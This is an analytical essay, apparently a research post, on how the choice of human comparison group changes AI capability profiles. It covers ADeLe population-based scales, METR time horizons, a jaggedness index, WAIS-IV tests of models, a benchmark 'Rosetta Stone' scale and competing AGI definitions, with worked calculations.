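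3. Language models receive the question, the success rate and a description of the people who took the test. They estimate what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.
4. For each group of related dimensions, the researchers take the questions for which that dimension is among the highest demands. They average the estimated difficulty at each level and fit a straight line through the averages. If difficulty is in powers of ten and the line has slope m, the base is 10^m.

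One question from PISA, an international school assessment, gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to his stride length and asks for his walking speed. The 15-year-olds who took it had a success rate of 19 percent, which would put the question at level 0.72 on a base-10 scale. If a language model estimated that only 10 percent of all people could solve it, the question would move up to level 1.

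The human data come from five tests:

| Test | People who took it | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009 | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011: school mathematics and science | Pupils in grades 4 and 8 | 300 |
| ICAR: number series and verbal reasoning | Mostly young adults, many of them students in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank: reasoning under a two-minute limit | 168,415 British adults, recruited at 40 to 69 | 13 |
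| ReliabilityBench: arithmetic, word puzzles, geography, science | 189 residents of the US and Britain | 401 |

Schoolchildren and English speakers make up most of these groups. Adults who never went to school and adults in poorer countries hardly appear in them, but they are a large part of the population that the language models have to estimate.

Romero and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the full sample's success rates. They gave five language models a subgroup's success rate on a question, such as that of the younger participants, and asked for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted rate.

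On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, while the unadjusted rate was off by about 13. The models also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the unadjusted rates. These comparisons average over somewhat different sets of groups and questions, but they provide no evidence that the models helped. The paper concludes that the method has low error and preserves the order of the questions, a conclusion that fits the ICAR results much better than the TIMSS results.

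Even on ICAR, the check is much easier than estimating results for the whole world from schoolchildren and volunteers, even hundreds of thousands of them. Each ICAR subgroup was part of the full sample it was used to predict, and everyone in that sample had chosen to take the test. For the whole world, there are no true figures to check the estimates against.

The language models' estimates for the world population also differ from one another. On TIMSS questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual rates by 9 percentage points on average, and those of the other four models by 43 to 45. The estimates should differ somewhat from the pupils' rates, because the world population isn't a grade 8 class, but the models can't all be right. If 60 percent of pupils solved a question and each model adjusted that figure downwards by its average difference, DeepSeek-V3.1 would put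 the world's rate at about 51 percent and the others at about 16 percent, or level 0.3 and level 0.8 on the base-10 scale. The choice of language model would then affect a question's level about as much as a real difference in difficulty.

The models' estimates also fit some countries much better than others. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries by how well the estimates fit. The correlation with the real results was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, and 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia. Sorting countries by fit guarantees some gap between the groups, but a scale for the whole world has to work for the second group too.

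The fitted bases differ a great deal between dimensions:

| Dimension | Base | Share of people who still succeed after two more levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 1 in 300 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 1 in 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 1 in 26 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 2 in 5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 3 in 5 |

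About one in 26 of the people who can do a task can also do one that requires two more levels of knowledge, but more than half can if it requires two more levels of spatial reasoning instead. Before this correction, the ADeLe scales used a base of 10 for every ability, so a system at level 4 in knowledge and spatial reasoning would have looked equally far above ordinary people in both.

The bases are probably rough, because each fitted line goes through at most five averages and the tests contain few questions at the highest levels. For social cognition the slope was negative, meaning that success became more common as the rated difficulty went up, probably because there were very few questions at levels 3 and 4. Spatial reasoning is also odd to measure without pictures, and its low base may mostly reflect the kind of spatial question that fits into a paragraph of text.

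The top of the scale is also far outside the data. Romero and colleagues describe level 5 as what one person in B^5 can do, which is about one in 3,400 for knowledge and about one in 33 million (fewer than 300 people alive) for volume. School tests and a two-minute reasoning test can't reveal anything about a group that small.

Romero and colleagues list as a contribution the finding that current AI stands higher in knowledge than in other dimensions when the scales are comparable. This is plausible, since a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read. But their results tables cover the test questions and the estimates of human success and give no levels for any AI system, so readers can't see how much higher AI stands in knowledge or which systems the finding applies to.

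The size of the lead would also depend on the reference population. The world's population includes small children and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues warn that AI may reach this kind of "human level" more easily than the level of educated, healthy adults. They argue that the choice of population matters less once the scale is fixed, just as people can use the metre without caring how its length was chosen. That is reasonable for comparing two systems on one dimension, but comparisons between dimensions still depend on how rare each level is in the reference population.

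*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) also rates benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on 18 abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's minds, but without the population estimate. Level 1 is meant to be something most adults can do and level 5 something only a small minority can. However, the team set the levels by intuition and defined them separately for each ability, so the same level on two abilities may not be equally rare.

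Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities matter most in their work, then combined the two to suggest where an employer might try AI first. The systems' scores differed more between abilities than between model families. The scale may be good enough for this purpose, because an employer could use these differences without knowing how many people reach each level. But the results don't show whether a system is better than the employee who does the job now, and the human profiles that would show this have only been proposed.

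### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon puts a task on a human scale by counting the working time a person needs for it. The researchers first time people on a set of tasks. They then have an AI system attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

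When a test becomes too easy, METR can add longer tasks and keep counting in hours, whereas a ratio to the old human baseline is capped by the test's maximum score. Its results already range from under two hours for OpenAI's o3 to 16 hours or more for an early Claude Mythos Preview. Romero and colleagues agree that a unit like this makes comparisons between AI and people more meaningful, but they object that the people timed are a very specific group and that the measure doesn't yet extend across different kinds of mental work.

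METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take skilled professionals, mostly in software and related fields, whom it paid to work on code they had never seen. In METR's small comparison, people who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times as fast. If that ratio held for all tasks, a horizon of 16 hours, or two days of work for a newcomer, would correspond to between 53 minutes and a little over three hours for a maintainer, which is at most a morning's work.

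Often, nobody has timed people on the longest tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Measuring these times is expensive because it means paying several professionals for days of work on each task. But the newest models' horizons fall in this range, so if the estimates for long tasks were twice the true times, those horizons would also be roughly twice as high as they should be.

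Time could in principle be a unit for any domain, and rough figures from other tests show what the result might look like. The computer science students on OSWorld took a median of about two minutes per task, and the best model in early 2026 still failed a third of the tasks. People read an analog clock in a few seconds, and the best model in March 2026 got about half of the clocks right. By the 50 percent rule, that model's horizon for clock reading would be a few seconds, when horizons for software were already in hours.

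These figures aren't real time horizons, because METR's method needs tasks of many different lengths and clock reading has only one. The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Romero and colleagues point to evidence for this in METR's data and to similar evidence from simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where AI success falls smoothly as a measure of difficulty rises. Including clock reading in the scale would be a much harder test of the assumption, because a model may fail to read a clock for reasons unrelated to how long people take, in which case the curve wouldn't fit at all.

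Working time is only one of the 18 dimensions in the scales that Romero and colleagues use, where it is called volume. A task can be long because there is a lot of it, like checking 200 pages for spelling mistakes, or short but very hard, like a competition problem that a medallist solves in ten minutes and most people never solve. A scale based only on hours would rank the proofreading far above the competition problem.

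The competition problem also has no single human time, because the medallist solves it in ten minutes and most people would never finish it. GPQA questions have the same difficulty, since scientists from other fields got most of them wrong. To give such a question a length in hours, researchers have to decide whose hours to count. If they timed physicists on physics, lawyers on law and members of the public on clocks, the axis would use hours throughout, but the people would differ by domain, as they do for Stanford's 100 percent line.

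## Does a common yardstick flatten or sharpen the profile?

Suppose a chart compares an AI system with specialists in science but with ordinary people in clock reading. Redrawing it with the same comparison group for every skill could make the AI's profile flatter or more jagged. For some claims, logic alone determines which. For the rest, it depends on whether the original chart used the strongest human groups where the AI is strong or where it is weak.

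### Four kinds of claim

Someone who claims that an AI system is ahead of people in domain X and behind them in domain Y can compare it with specialists or average people in each domain, which gives four possible claims. The table shows what each claim implies about how the system compares with the same group in both domains, assuming that specialists beat the average person at both tasks.

| Claim | Against average people in both | Against specialists in both |
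|---|---|---|
| At least expert-level in X, below average in Y | Ahead in X, behind in Y | Level or ahead in X, behind in Y |
| Above average in X, below expert in Y | Ahead in X, unknown in Y | Unknown in X, behind in Y |
| At least expert-level in X, below expert in Y | Ahead in X, unknown in Y | Level or ahead in X, behind in Y |
| Above average in X, below average in Y | Ahead in X, behind in Y | Unknown in X, behind in Y |

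Readers can work out how a system compares with both experts and average adults on both tasks only if the claim has the form "at least expert-level in X, below average in Y". Stanford's contrast between an Olympiad gold medal and clock reading has this form. A system that matches Olympiad medallists also beats the average adult at competition mathematics, and a system that reads clocks worse than ordinary adults also reads them worse than people who are unusually good at it.

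For a claim like this, a common comparison group always sharpens the profile. If ordinary adults replace the Olympiad contestants, the AI's lead in mathematics grows by the gap between the two groups, while its deficit on clocks stays the same. If expert clock readers replace the ordinary adults, the lead stays the same and the deficit grows, though probably only a little, since ordinary adults already read about 90 percent of the clocks correctly.

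"Above average in X, below expert in Y" is compatible with a flat profile. A system halfway between average people and specialists in every domain would fit this claim for any pair of domains. A system that fits it could even be better in Y than in X by a common measure. For example, GPT-4 out-argued ordinary internet users in many online debates, and on the essay part of the bar exam it scored below most of the people who passed. Few internet users could write a passing bar essay, so GPT-4 would presumably be ahead of them in both domains, even though a headline could call it good at persuasion and weak at law.

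The last two claims in the table already use one group, but the contrast may disappear when the group changes. A system that beats specialists at chemistry but loses to them at law may be well ahead of the average person in both. A system that beats average people at chemistry but not at cooking may also be behind specialists in both. In either case, the two results may still differ, but a reader would no longer see the system as strong in one domain and weak in the other.

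All of this assumes that the experts are better than average at the task. The practitioners who picked the winners of A/B tests did no better than chance, so a system could beat them and still do worse than random guessing. The self-described English experts on Prolific scored half a point below people who claimed no expertise. In cases like these, "expert-level" doesn't imply "above average", so the guarantee in the first row of the table fails.

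### Reworking the jaggedness index

The four cases give the direction of the change but not its size. Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index that measures how uneven a profile is. It has three steps:

1. Find the AI's z-score on each task, measured against the human group.
2. Replace any z-score above 3 with 3 and any below −3 with −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. (The limit of 3 is an example, and another would do.)
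3. Take the standard deviation of the resulting z-scores:

J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

The index is 0 for a system that is two standard deviations above people on every task, or two below on every task. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the z-scores.

The paper's worked example has two tasks. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on the 2025 AIME, where the human mean was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z-score is 1.99. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles it scored 41 percent, where the human mean was 64.2 and the standard deviation 22.8, so its z-score is −1.02. The index is half the difference between the two z-scores, or 1.50.

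The two human means come from very different people. The ARC mean comes from Mechanical Turk crowdworkers, and the AIME mean from students who were invited after doing well enough in an earlier contest. The Mathematical Association of America's *AMC 10/12 Statistical Results for 2000* lists 1,201 AIME qualifiers among the 106,994 students who officially took the AMC 10 that year, or about 1 in 90. Morris and colleagues do call the AIME group expert, and they use the example to illustrate the method, not to endorse the two tests.

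Their formula can also use the same kind of person for both tasks, but nobody has measured the human scores this requires. Ordinary adults would probably score close to zero on the AIME, so the mathematics z-score would reach the limit of 3. A group as highly selected for puzzle-solving as the AIME students are for mathematics might average 90 percent on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The last two rows below are calculated from these assumptions and don't appear in the paper.

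| Comparison group | Mathematics z-score (2.5 Pro) | ARC z-score (2.5 Pro) | Index, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Index, Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME students and crowdworkers (published) | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary adults for both (own calculation) | 3 (limit) | −1.02 | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| A skilled group for both (own calculation) | 1.99 | −3 (limit) | 2.49 | 1.89 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks more jagged against either common group. The result for ordinary adults hardly depends on their assumed AIME scores. Even if they averaged 2 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5, the model's z-score would still be above 3. The result for the skilled group depends more on its assumed ARC score. The two testers in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) scored 97 and 98 percent, so a mean of 90 isn't too high for people who are good at such puzzles. With a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, the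 index would fall from 2.49 to 1.97, still above the published 1.50.

Much of the jump for the skilled group comes from its narrower spread. Raising the mean from 64.2 to 90 while keeping the old standard deviation would move the ARC z-score from −1.02 to −2.15. Also cutting the standard deviation to 10 moves it to −4.9, before the limit applies. A new comparison group therefore changes both the zero point and the unit of a z-score, and a group whose scores are close together makes any shortfall look bigger.

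The published ARC z-score also has a flaw unrelated to the choice of people. Its standard deviation of 22.8 points, taken from the paper by LeGris and colleagues, measures how success rates vary across the 400 puzzles, but the index requires the spread across people. In the same data, 33.8 percent of participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7 percent solved none, which implies a spread between people of roughly 30 points after allowing for luck on only five puzzles each. With 30, the ARC z-score would be −0.77 and the mixed index 1.38. Using ordinary adults for both tasks would give 1.89, so the common group still sharpens the profile.

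Those shares also don't look like the bell curve that Morris and colleagues assume when they place Gemini 2.5 Pro in roughly the bottom 16 percent of people on ARC. About 16 percent of people solved none of their five puzzles, and others solved only one or two.

Gemini 3 Pro's profile is smoother than its predecessor's in every row, by about 0.6 to 0.75 points, whichever comparison group is used. But whether it has a weakness depends on the group, because its 75 percent on ARC-AGI-1 is above the crowdworkers' mean and 1.5 standard deviations below the assumed skilled group's.

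The index is also unreliable for the strongest systems. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 is only 1.57 standard deviations above the crowdworkers, because the test leaves little room above them. A system with perfect scores on both tests would have an index between 0.47 and 0.75, depending on the row of the table, although neither test would have shown any weakness. On tests with more room at the top, the limit of 3 causes the opposite error and can make an uneven profile look flat when the AI is far above a weak common group. A system 4 standard deviations above ordinary adults in one domain and 12 in another gets a 3 in both, and an index of 0. Against specialists, the same system might be 0.5 ahead in one domain and 2.5 in the other, for an index of 1.

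### When a common group sharpens the profile

The example with two tasks follows a general rule. Suppose that one scale measures ability in every domain, with average adults at zero. Call the AI's ability in a domain A and the level of the human group it faces there G. A mixed chart shows the gap, A − G. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same domains. Then:

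Var(A − G) = Var(A) + Var(G) − 2 Cov(A, G)

If average adults are the group everywhere, G is zero in every domain and the variance of the gaps is simply Var(A). The common group therefore gives the more uneven profile when Var(A) is larger than the whole right-hand side, which simplifies to:

Cov(A, G) > ½ Var(G)

A common group sharpens the profile if, on average, a step up in the strength of the human group researchers used goes with more than half a step up in the AI's ability. This happens when researchers use strong groups where AI is strong. The common group flattens the profile if the human group's strength has little to do with the AI's ability, or if researchers use strong groups where AI is weak.

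An invented chart shows that a common yardstick can either flatten or sharpen a profile, even with the same human groups. The chart compares two AI systems with specialists in chemistry and law, and with average adults in clock reading and everyday reasoning. The specialists are 3 units above average adults. One system is stronger in chemistry and law than in the other two tasks, while the other is modestly capable at all four.

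| Domain | Group's level | Bookish system: ability | Bookish system: gap shown | All-rounder: ability | All-rounder: gap shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Law | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Clock reading | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyday reasoning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | | 2.06 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.58 |

On the mixed chart, the bookish system looks nearly level with people, within one unit of them everywhere. When it is compared with average adults throughout, its unevenness almost triples, from 0.71 to 2.06. The covariance between the system's level and the comparison group's level is 3, which is more than 1.125, half the variance of the group's level.

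A common yardstick flattens the all-rounder's profile. The chart compares it with ordinary people in some domains, where it leads, and with specialists in others, where it trails, so it seems to be good at clocks and bad at law. When it is measured against average adults in every domain, it is one or two units ahead in all of them, and its unevenness falls from 1.58 to 0.50. The covariance is zero because its average ability is the same in the domains with specialists as in the others.

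With only two kinds of group, a common group sharpens the profile if the AI's average ability in the domains with specialists exceeds its average ability in the domains with ordinary people by more than half the distance between the two groups. The bookish system meets this condition, since its averages are 3.5 and −0.5, a difference of 4, and half the distance is 1.5. The description "above average in X, below expert in Y" can fit very different profiles. For example, a system 0.2 above average adults in X and 0.2 below specialists in Y looks almost even in a mixed chart, but its abilities are 0.2 and 2.8.

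Published charts tend to resemble the bookish case. The frontier chart by Margondai and colleagues compares AI with physicians and doctoral-level specialists where AI leads, and with an assumed human score of 100 percent on household tasks and simulated office work, where it trails. No real group would score a perfect 100. If a sample of adults did the office tasks and scored 85, the AI's deficit would shrink and the profile would flatten slightly. But the same adults would do far worse than specialists on GPQA, so using them as the comparison throughout would increase the AI's leads much more than it would reduce its deficits.

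### One sample of adults for everything

A few studies have compared AI systems with the same group of people across domains, mostly by giving the systems a human intelligence test. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) for six models from around 2024. The test's norms come from a large sample of adults, and each index has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Trained clinical psychologists scored the models' answers by the usual rules.

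Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest perceptual reasoning score of the six models, but its results were still very uneven. It scored 145 in both verbal comprehension and working memory, at the 99.9th percentile of people, and 81 in perceptual reasoning, which covers picture puzzles, at the 10th percentile. The other five models scored between 50 and 58 in perceptual reasoning, below the 1st percentile. All six were at the 0.1st percentile on picture completion, which involves finding the important missing part of a picture.

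Applying the jaggedness index formula to each model's three scores gives 2.01 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.35 to 2.77 for the others, where the highest possible value is 2.83. If verbal and perceptual scores correlate at about 0.6, as they roughly do on tests of this kind, fewer than one adult in 100,000 would have a 64-point gap between them. These results make the study the clearest evidence that comparing models with a single sample of people can give a sharply uneven profile.

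Part of the working memory score, however, comes from repeating strings of digits, which is hard for a person who has heard them once and easy for a model that still has the whole string in its input. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues more generally that standardising a test on people makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't establish that the test measures the same ability in a machine. A z-score of 3 for digit repetition therefore makes the profile more uneven but reveals little about the model's memory.

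The age of the human sample also matters. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), an earlier study with the same test, used norms for people aged 25 to 29 throughout. Older adults usually do worse on picture puzzles and decline less on vocabulary, so norms for people in their seventies would give a model higher picture scores.

The models are also old. To follow newer ones, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote harder tests and ran them on six Gemini models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy on algebra problems drawn as pictures of balance scales rose from 31 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 97 percent for 3.1 Pro, which also scored 97 percent on the problems in words. On finding what is missing from an image, accuracy stayed between 53 and 55 percent for the first three models and then rose to 80. The paper's summary calls this kind of visual skill largely stagnant, which fits the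 older models better than the newest ones. The weakness in picture reasoning has clearly shrunk, but no people took the new tests, so the results can't show by how much on the human scale, or where Gemini 3.1 Pro would stand among adults.

Another shared reference is a well-educated adult. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 against that standard in ten areas of mental ability, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reanalysed the scores. GPT-5's ordinary average was 58 percent. The paper's preferred measure combines many kinds of average, from the ordinary one, where strengths offset weaknesses, to ones that a single near-zero score pulls close to zero. On that measure GPT-5 got 24 percent, mainly because it scored 0 on storing new long-term memories. The drop reflects how uneven the ten scores were when compared with one kind of person. It doesn't show whether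 using a different comparison group for each ability would have made them look more even, since nobody scored GPT-5 that way.

### Human groups on a scale made from AI scores

Another approach starts from the AI models and places people among them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds a single scale for models that took different tests. A single test can only distinguish between models that score well above zero and well below the maximum, and models pass through that range quickly. The paper's statistical method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty to join overlapping tests into one long scale. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it.

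The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, posted in March 2026, adds human groups to the scale by treating each group as if it were another model. It uses published human scores on the same benchmarks and gets this ranking:

| Human group | Capability | Position among the models |
|---|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 | Frontier models passed this in late 2022 |
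| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 (2.81), the strongest model in the data |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Above every model in the data |

The ranking looks sensible, but the Lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get it, which left mostly technical and scientific tests. With all 38 included, average humans rank above both skilled generalists and domain experts. Nobody believes a random adult is more capable overall than a specialist, so this result comes from the method.

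The difficulty numbers come from AI results, so common-sense tests that models long did badly on, such as SimpleBench, VPCT and ARC-AGI-1, count as very hard. People find these tests easy, and the average humans in the data mostly took them, so the method treats their high marks as a sign of great ability. The skilled generalists look weak because they mostly took scientific and technical tests such as GPQA Diamond.

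The Policy Lab then added estimates of the missing human scores by hand, to see whether better coverage would correct the order. Most of the expert groups moved back above average humans, but average humans still ranked higher than they should. The Lab attributes the remaining error to its lack of average human scores for the hard benchmarks. That is probably part of the cause, but the Lab also describes a problem that more data can't fix. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost always answer a common-sense question too, while AI models often solve the chemistry problem but get the common-sense question wrong. If SimpleBench is easier than GPQA for people but harder for models, no single order of difficulty fits both.

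The analysis therefore isn't evidence that a common scale flattens the profile, because one number per system can't show a profile in the first place. The clean ranking also depends on leaving out the eight benchmarks on which the human and AI orders disagree most, where AI's weaknesses relative to ordinary people would appear. The Lab acknowledges this, limits its claims to technical and scientific benchmark skills, and is working on a version with several axes.

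Even on the remaining tests, there is very little human data. The three scores for domain experts come from two tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU, and the top performers are one Olympiad medallist and the best player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. The Lab forecasts that models will reach top-performer level in October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028. This ten-month interval seems much too narrow for a target based on two people's scores on two tests.

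A commenter on the post objected that models can't have passed average humans or experts in any ordinary sense, because those people are still employable. The Lab replied that matching experts on closed-ended questions doesn't mean replacing them at work. The reply is fair, but it implies that "domain expert" on this scale means something like "a specialist's accuracy on exam questions".

### The same people or the same rule?

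A common yardstick can mean giving every test to the same people, as Burnell and colleagues propose with a representative sample of adults. It can also mean applying the same rule in every domain, such as comparing AI with the median practitioner. That rule picks different people in each domain: the median lawyer for law, the median chemist for chemistry, and more or less any adult for clock reading, since almost everyone reads clocks at work.

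The invented chart that uses specialists for chemistry and law and average adults for clocks and everyday reasoning is consistent under the practitioner rule, because it compares the AI with people who do each task. It gave the bookish system an unevenness of 0.71, compared with 2.06 when the same people were used for every task. Choosing the comparison group for each task by the same rule, instead of using the same people throughout, can therefore make a profile much flatter without any change in the AI's answers.

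The best argument for flattening is that people specialise. Nobody expects a random adult to know contract law, so an AI's huge lead over that adult in law mostly measures how few people study it. Any competent lawyer would have a large lead too. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, notes that humans are jagged relative to each other. On the invented scale, a chemist who is 3 units above average in chemistry and average in the other three domains would have an unevenness of 1.30. A yardstick that makes every trained person look jagged may be a poor one for calling AI strange. Many of AI's peaks would shrink if it were compared with practitioners instead. On MMLU, OpenAI's o1 beat the crowdworkers by 56 points and the estimated expert score by one.

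The OECD's AI Capability Indicators use another kind of common rule. They describe nine areas of ability, each in five levels leading up to full human equivalence, and place current AI systems between levels 2 and 3 across all nine. This profile is almost flat, but part of the flatness probably comes from having only five levels. The levels are broad, so two abilities can both be at level 3 when one has only just reached it and the other is close to level 4. The indicators therefore support the argument about specialisation less than they seem to.

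Using the same comparison group for every test would probably sharpen most current profiles. Comparing one AI system with the median lawyer, chemist and radiologist sets it against a composite person who doesn't exist. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and checking whether a system shares that pattern requires giving all the tests to one group of people. The WAIS-IV results show that the models of 2024 broke the pattern badly. Romero and colleagues' claim that AI stands higher in knowledge than in other dimensions, relative to the world's population, also supports sharpening, as does the reworked Gemini index. Each piece of evidence has weaknesses, but because the weaknesses differ, the shared conclusion is more likely to be right.

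There is much less evidence about comparisons that choose the human group by the same rule in every domain, such as always using the median practitioner, because nobody has tested median practitioners across many domains under one protocol. The human groups in existing charts range from Olympiad contestants to students new to the software they were using, so a chart that mixes them uses neither the same people nor the same rule throughout.

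A consistent rule wouldn't always flatten the profile either. One possible rule is to compare AI with capable people who are new to the subject, which describes both the OSWorld students and the scientists who answered GPQA questions outside their own field. The best AI scores are about 94 percent on GPQA Diamond and 66 percent on OSWorld, so AI is 72 points ahead of the newcomers in science and 6 behind them in computer use. Against practitioners, the lead in science falls to about 13 points, but experienced office workers would probably beat the students on OSWorld, which would widen the deficit there.

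A stronger comparison group can only lower the peaks in a model's profile. It barely changes the valleys in everyday tasks, which ordinary adults do. The model that read about half of the clocks correctly in March 2026 is 40 points behind ordinary adults at reading clocks, whether the chart compares its legal skills with those of lawyers or the general public.

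## Which comparison group suits which question

Lawyers and members of the public are both sensible comparison groups for an AI system's legal skills, but they suit different questions. A company choosing between a law firm and an AI system needs to know how the system compares with lawyers. That comparison reveals little about whether the system has the all-round abilities of a person, because most people can't draft a contract.

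### Whose abilities count as general intelligence

Anyone who defines AGI has to choose the people that an AI system must match. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose the well-educated adult, whom a system must at least equal in both the range and the depth of mental ability. Each of the ten areas in which they scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 is worth 10 points:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
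|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 percent in this definition stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, not for someone with a college degree. A typical graduate would probably score below 100. If graduates averaged 85, for example, GPT-5 would be 28 points behind them, compared with 43 points behind the 100 percent standard.

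*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) uses a different comparison group for each skill. Its scale has five levels. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so an AI system's English writing would be compared only with that of literate adults.

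Leaving unskilled people out of the comparison group makes a large difference for rare skills. Suppose one adult in 50 can do bookkeeping, and an AI system does it as well as the median bookkeeper. The system then outperforms half the bookkeepers and everyone else, or 99 percent of adults. It would be at about the 99th percentile of the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues propose, but only "Competent" on the DeepMind scale, which compares systems with skilled adults.

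The scale also shows how vague some older definitions are. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The DeepMind researchers match this to their "Virtuoso" level, although the charter doesn't mention the 99th percentile. A reader who took "humans" to mean the median skilled worker would put the definition two levels lower.

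The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a 2026 survey, sets a much more specific bar for AGI. A system counts as AGI if it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

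The Institute fixes the human standard at 2025 performance, which is sensible because professionals who work with AI assistants would otherwise raise the standard every year. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the survey panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, a median date of 2050. Someone who expects AI to match a well-educated adult within a few years could therefore agree with that forecast.

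Two hypothetical systems show how an AI could meet one definition but not another. The "bright graduate" matches a highly proficient educated adult in all ten of Hendrycks's areas but performs like a new recruit in any profession. The "forgetful professional" beats 90th-percentile professionals on 95 percent of their tasks, at three times their cost, but can't retain anything it learns from one session to the next.

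| Definition | Bright graduate | Forgetful professional |
|---|---|---|
| Well-educated adult | Passes | Fails, with 90 percent at most |
| At least the median skilled adult | Fails on specialised work | Unclear, because the scale also requires learning new skills |
| 90th-percentile professional | Fails | Passes |

Hendrycks and colleagues would probably doubt that an AI system without long-term memory could do 95 percent of most office jobs. They note that developers make up for the missing memory by giving a model very long inputs, but argue that this fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

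Some claims that AGI has arrived mix definitions of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It combines a demanding comparison group, the well-educated adult, with an easy rule about tasks, since it requires only many tasks while Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten areas. The paper is a demonstration by a single author, who chose the definitions and did all the scoring, but readers can check this mismatch themselves.

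For a claim about general intelligence, the well-educated adult seems the best of these comparison groups, because the AI is compared with the same kind of person on every task. Testing a sample of real adults would still be better than only describing one.

### The expert who doesn't exist

The DeepMind scale and the Forecasting Institute's definition both compare AI with a composite expert who knows chemistry as well as a chemist, law as well as a lawyer, and so on in every field. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude this comparison, calling the composite a "superhuman aggregate" of educated people's knowledge and skills.

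A rough calculation shows how unusual the composite is. If one adult in 1,000 is a chemist and one in 1,000 is a lawyer, the top tenth of each profession is one adult in 10,000. If being in one group were unrelated to being in the other, one adult in 100 million would be in both, or about 60 people in the world. With a third profession of the same size, the expected number would be close to zero. The true numbers are presumably lower, because each career takes years.

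Comparing an AI system with a composite of specialists, each scored only in their own field, can make it look weaker than every real person in the comparison. Suppose a lawyer scores 90 in law and 20 in chemistry, a chemist scores 20 in law and 90 in chemistry, and an AI system scores 80 in both. The composite scores 90 in both subjects, so the system falls short in each. But the system averages 80 across the two, while each person averages 55. It would be accurate to report that AI "still trails human experts in law and chemistry", and also that AI knows more about the two subjects together than either expert.

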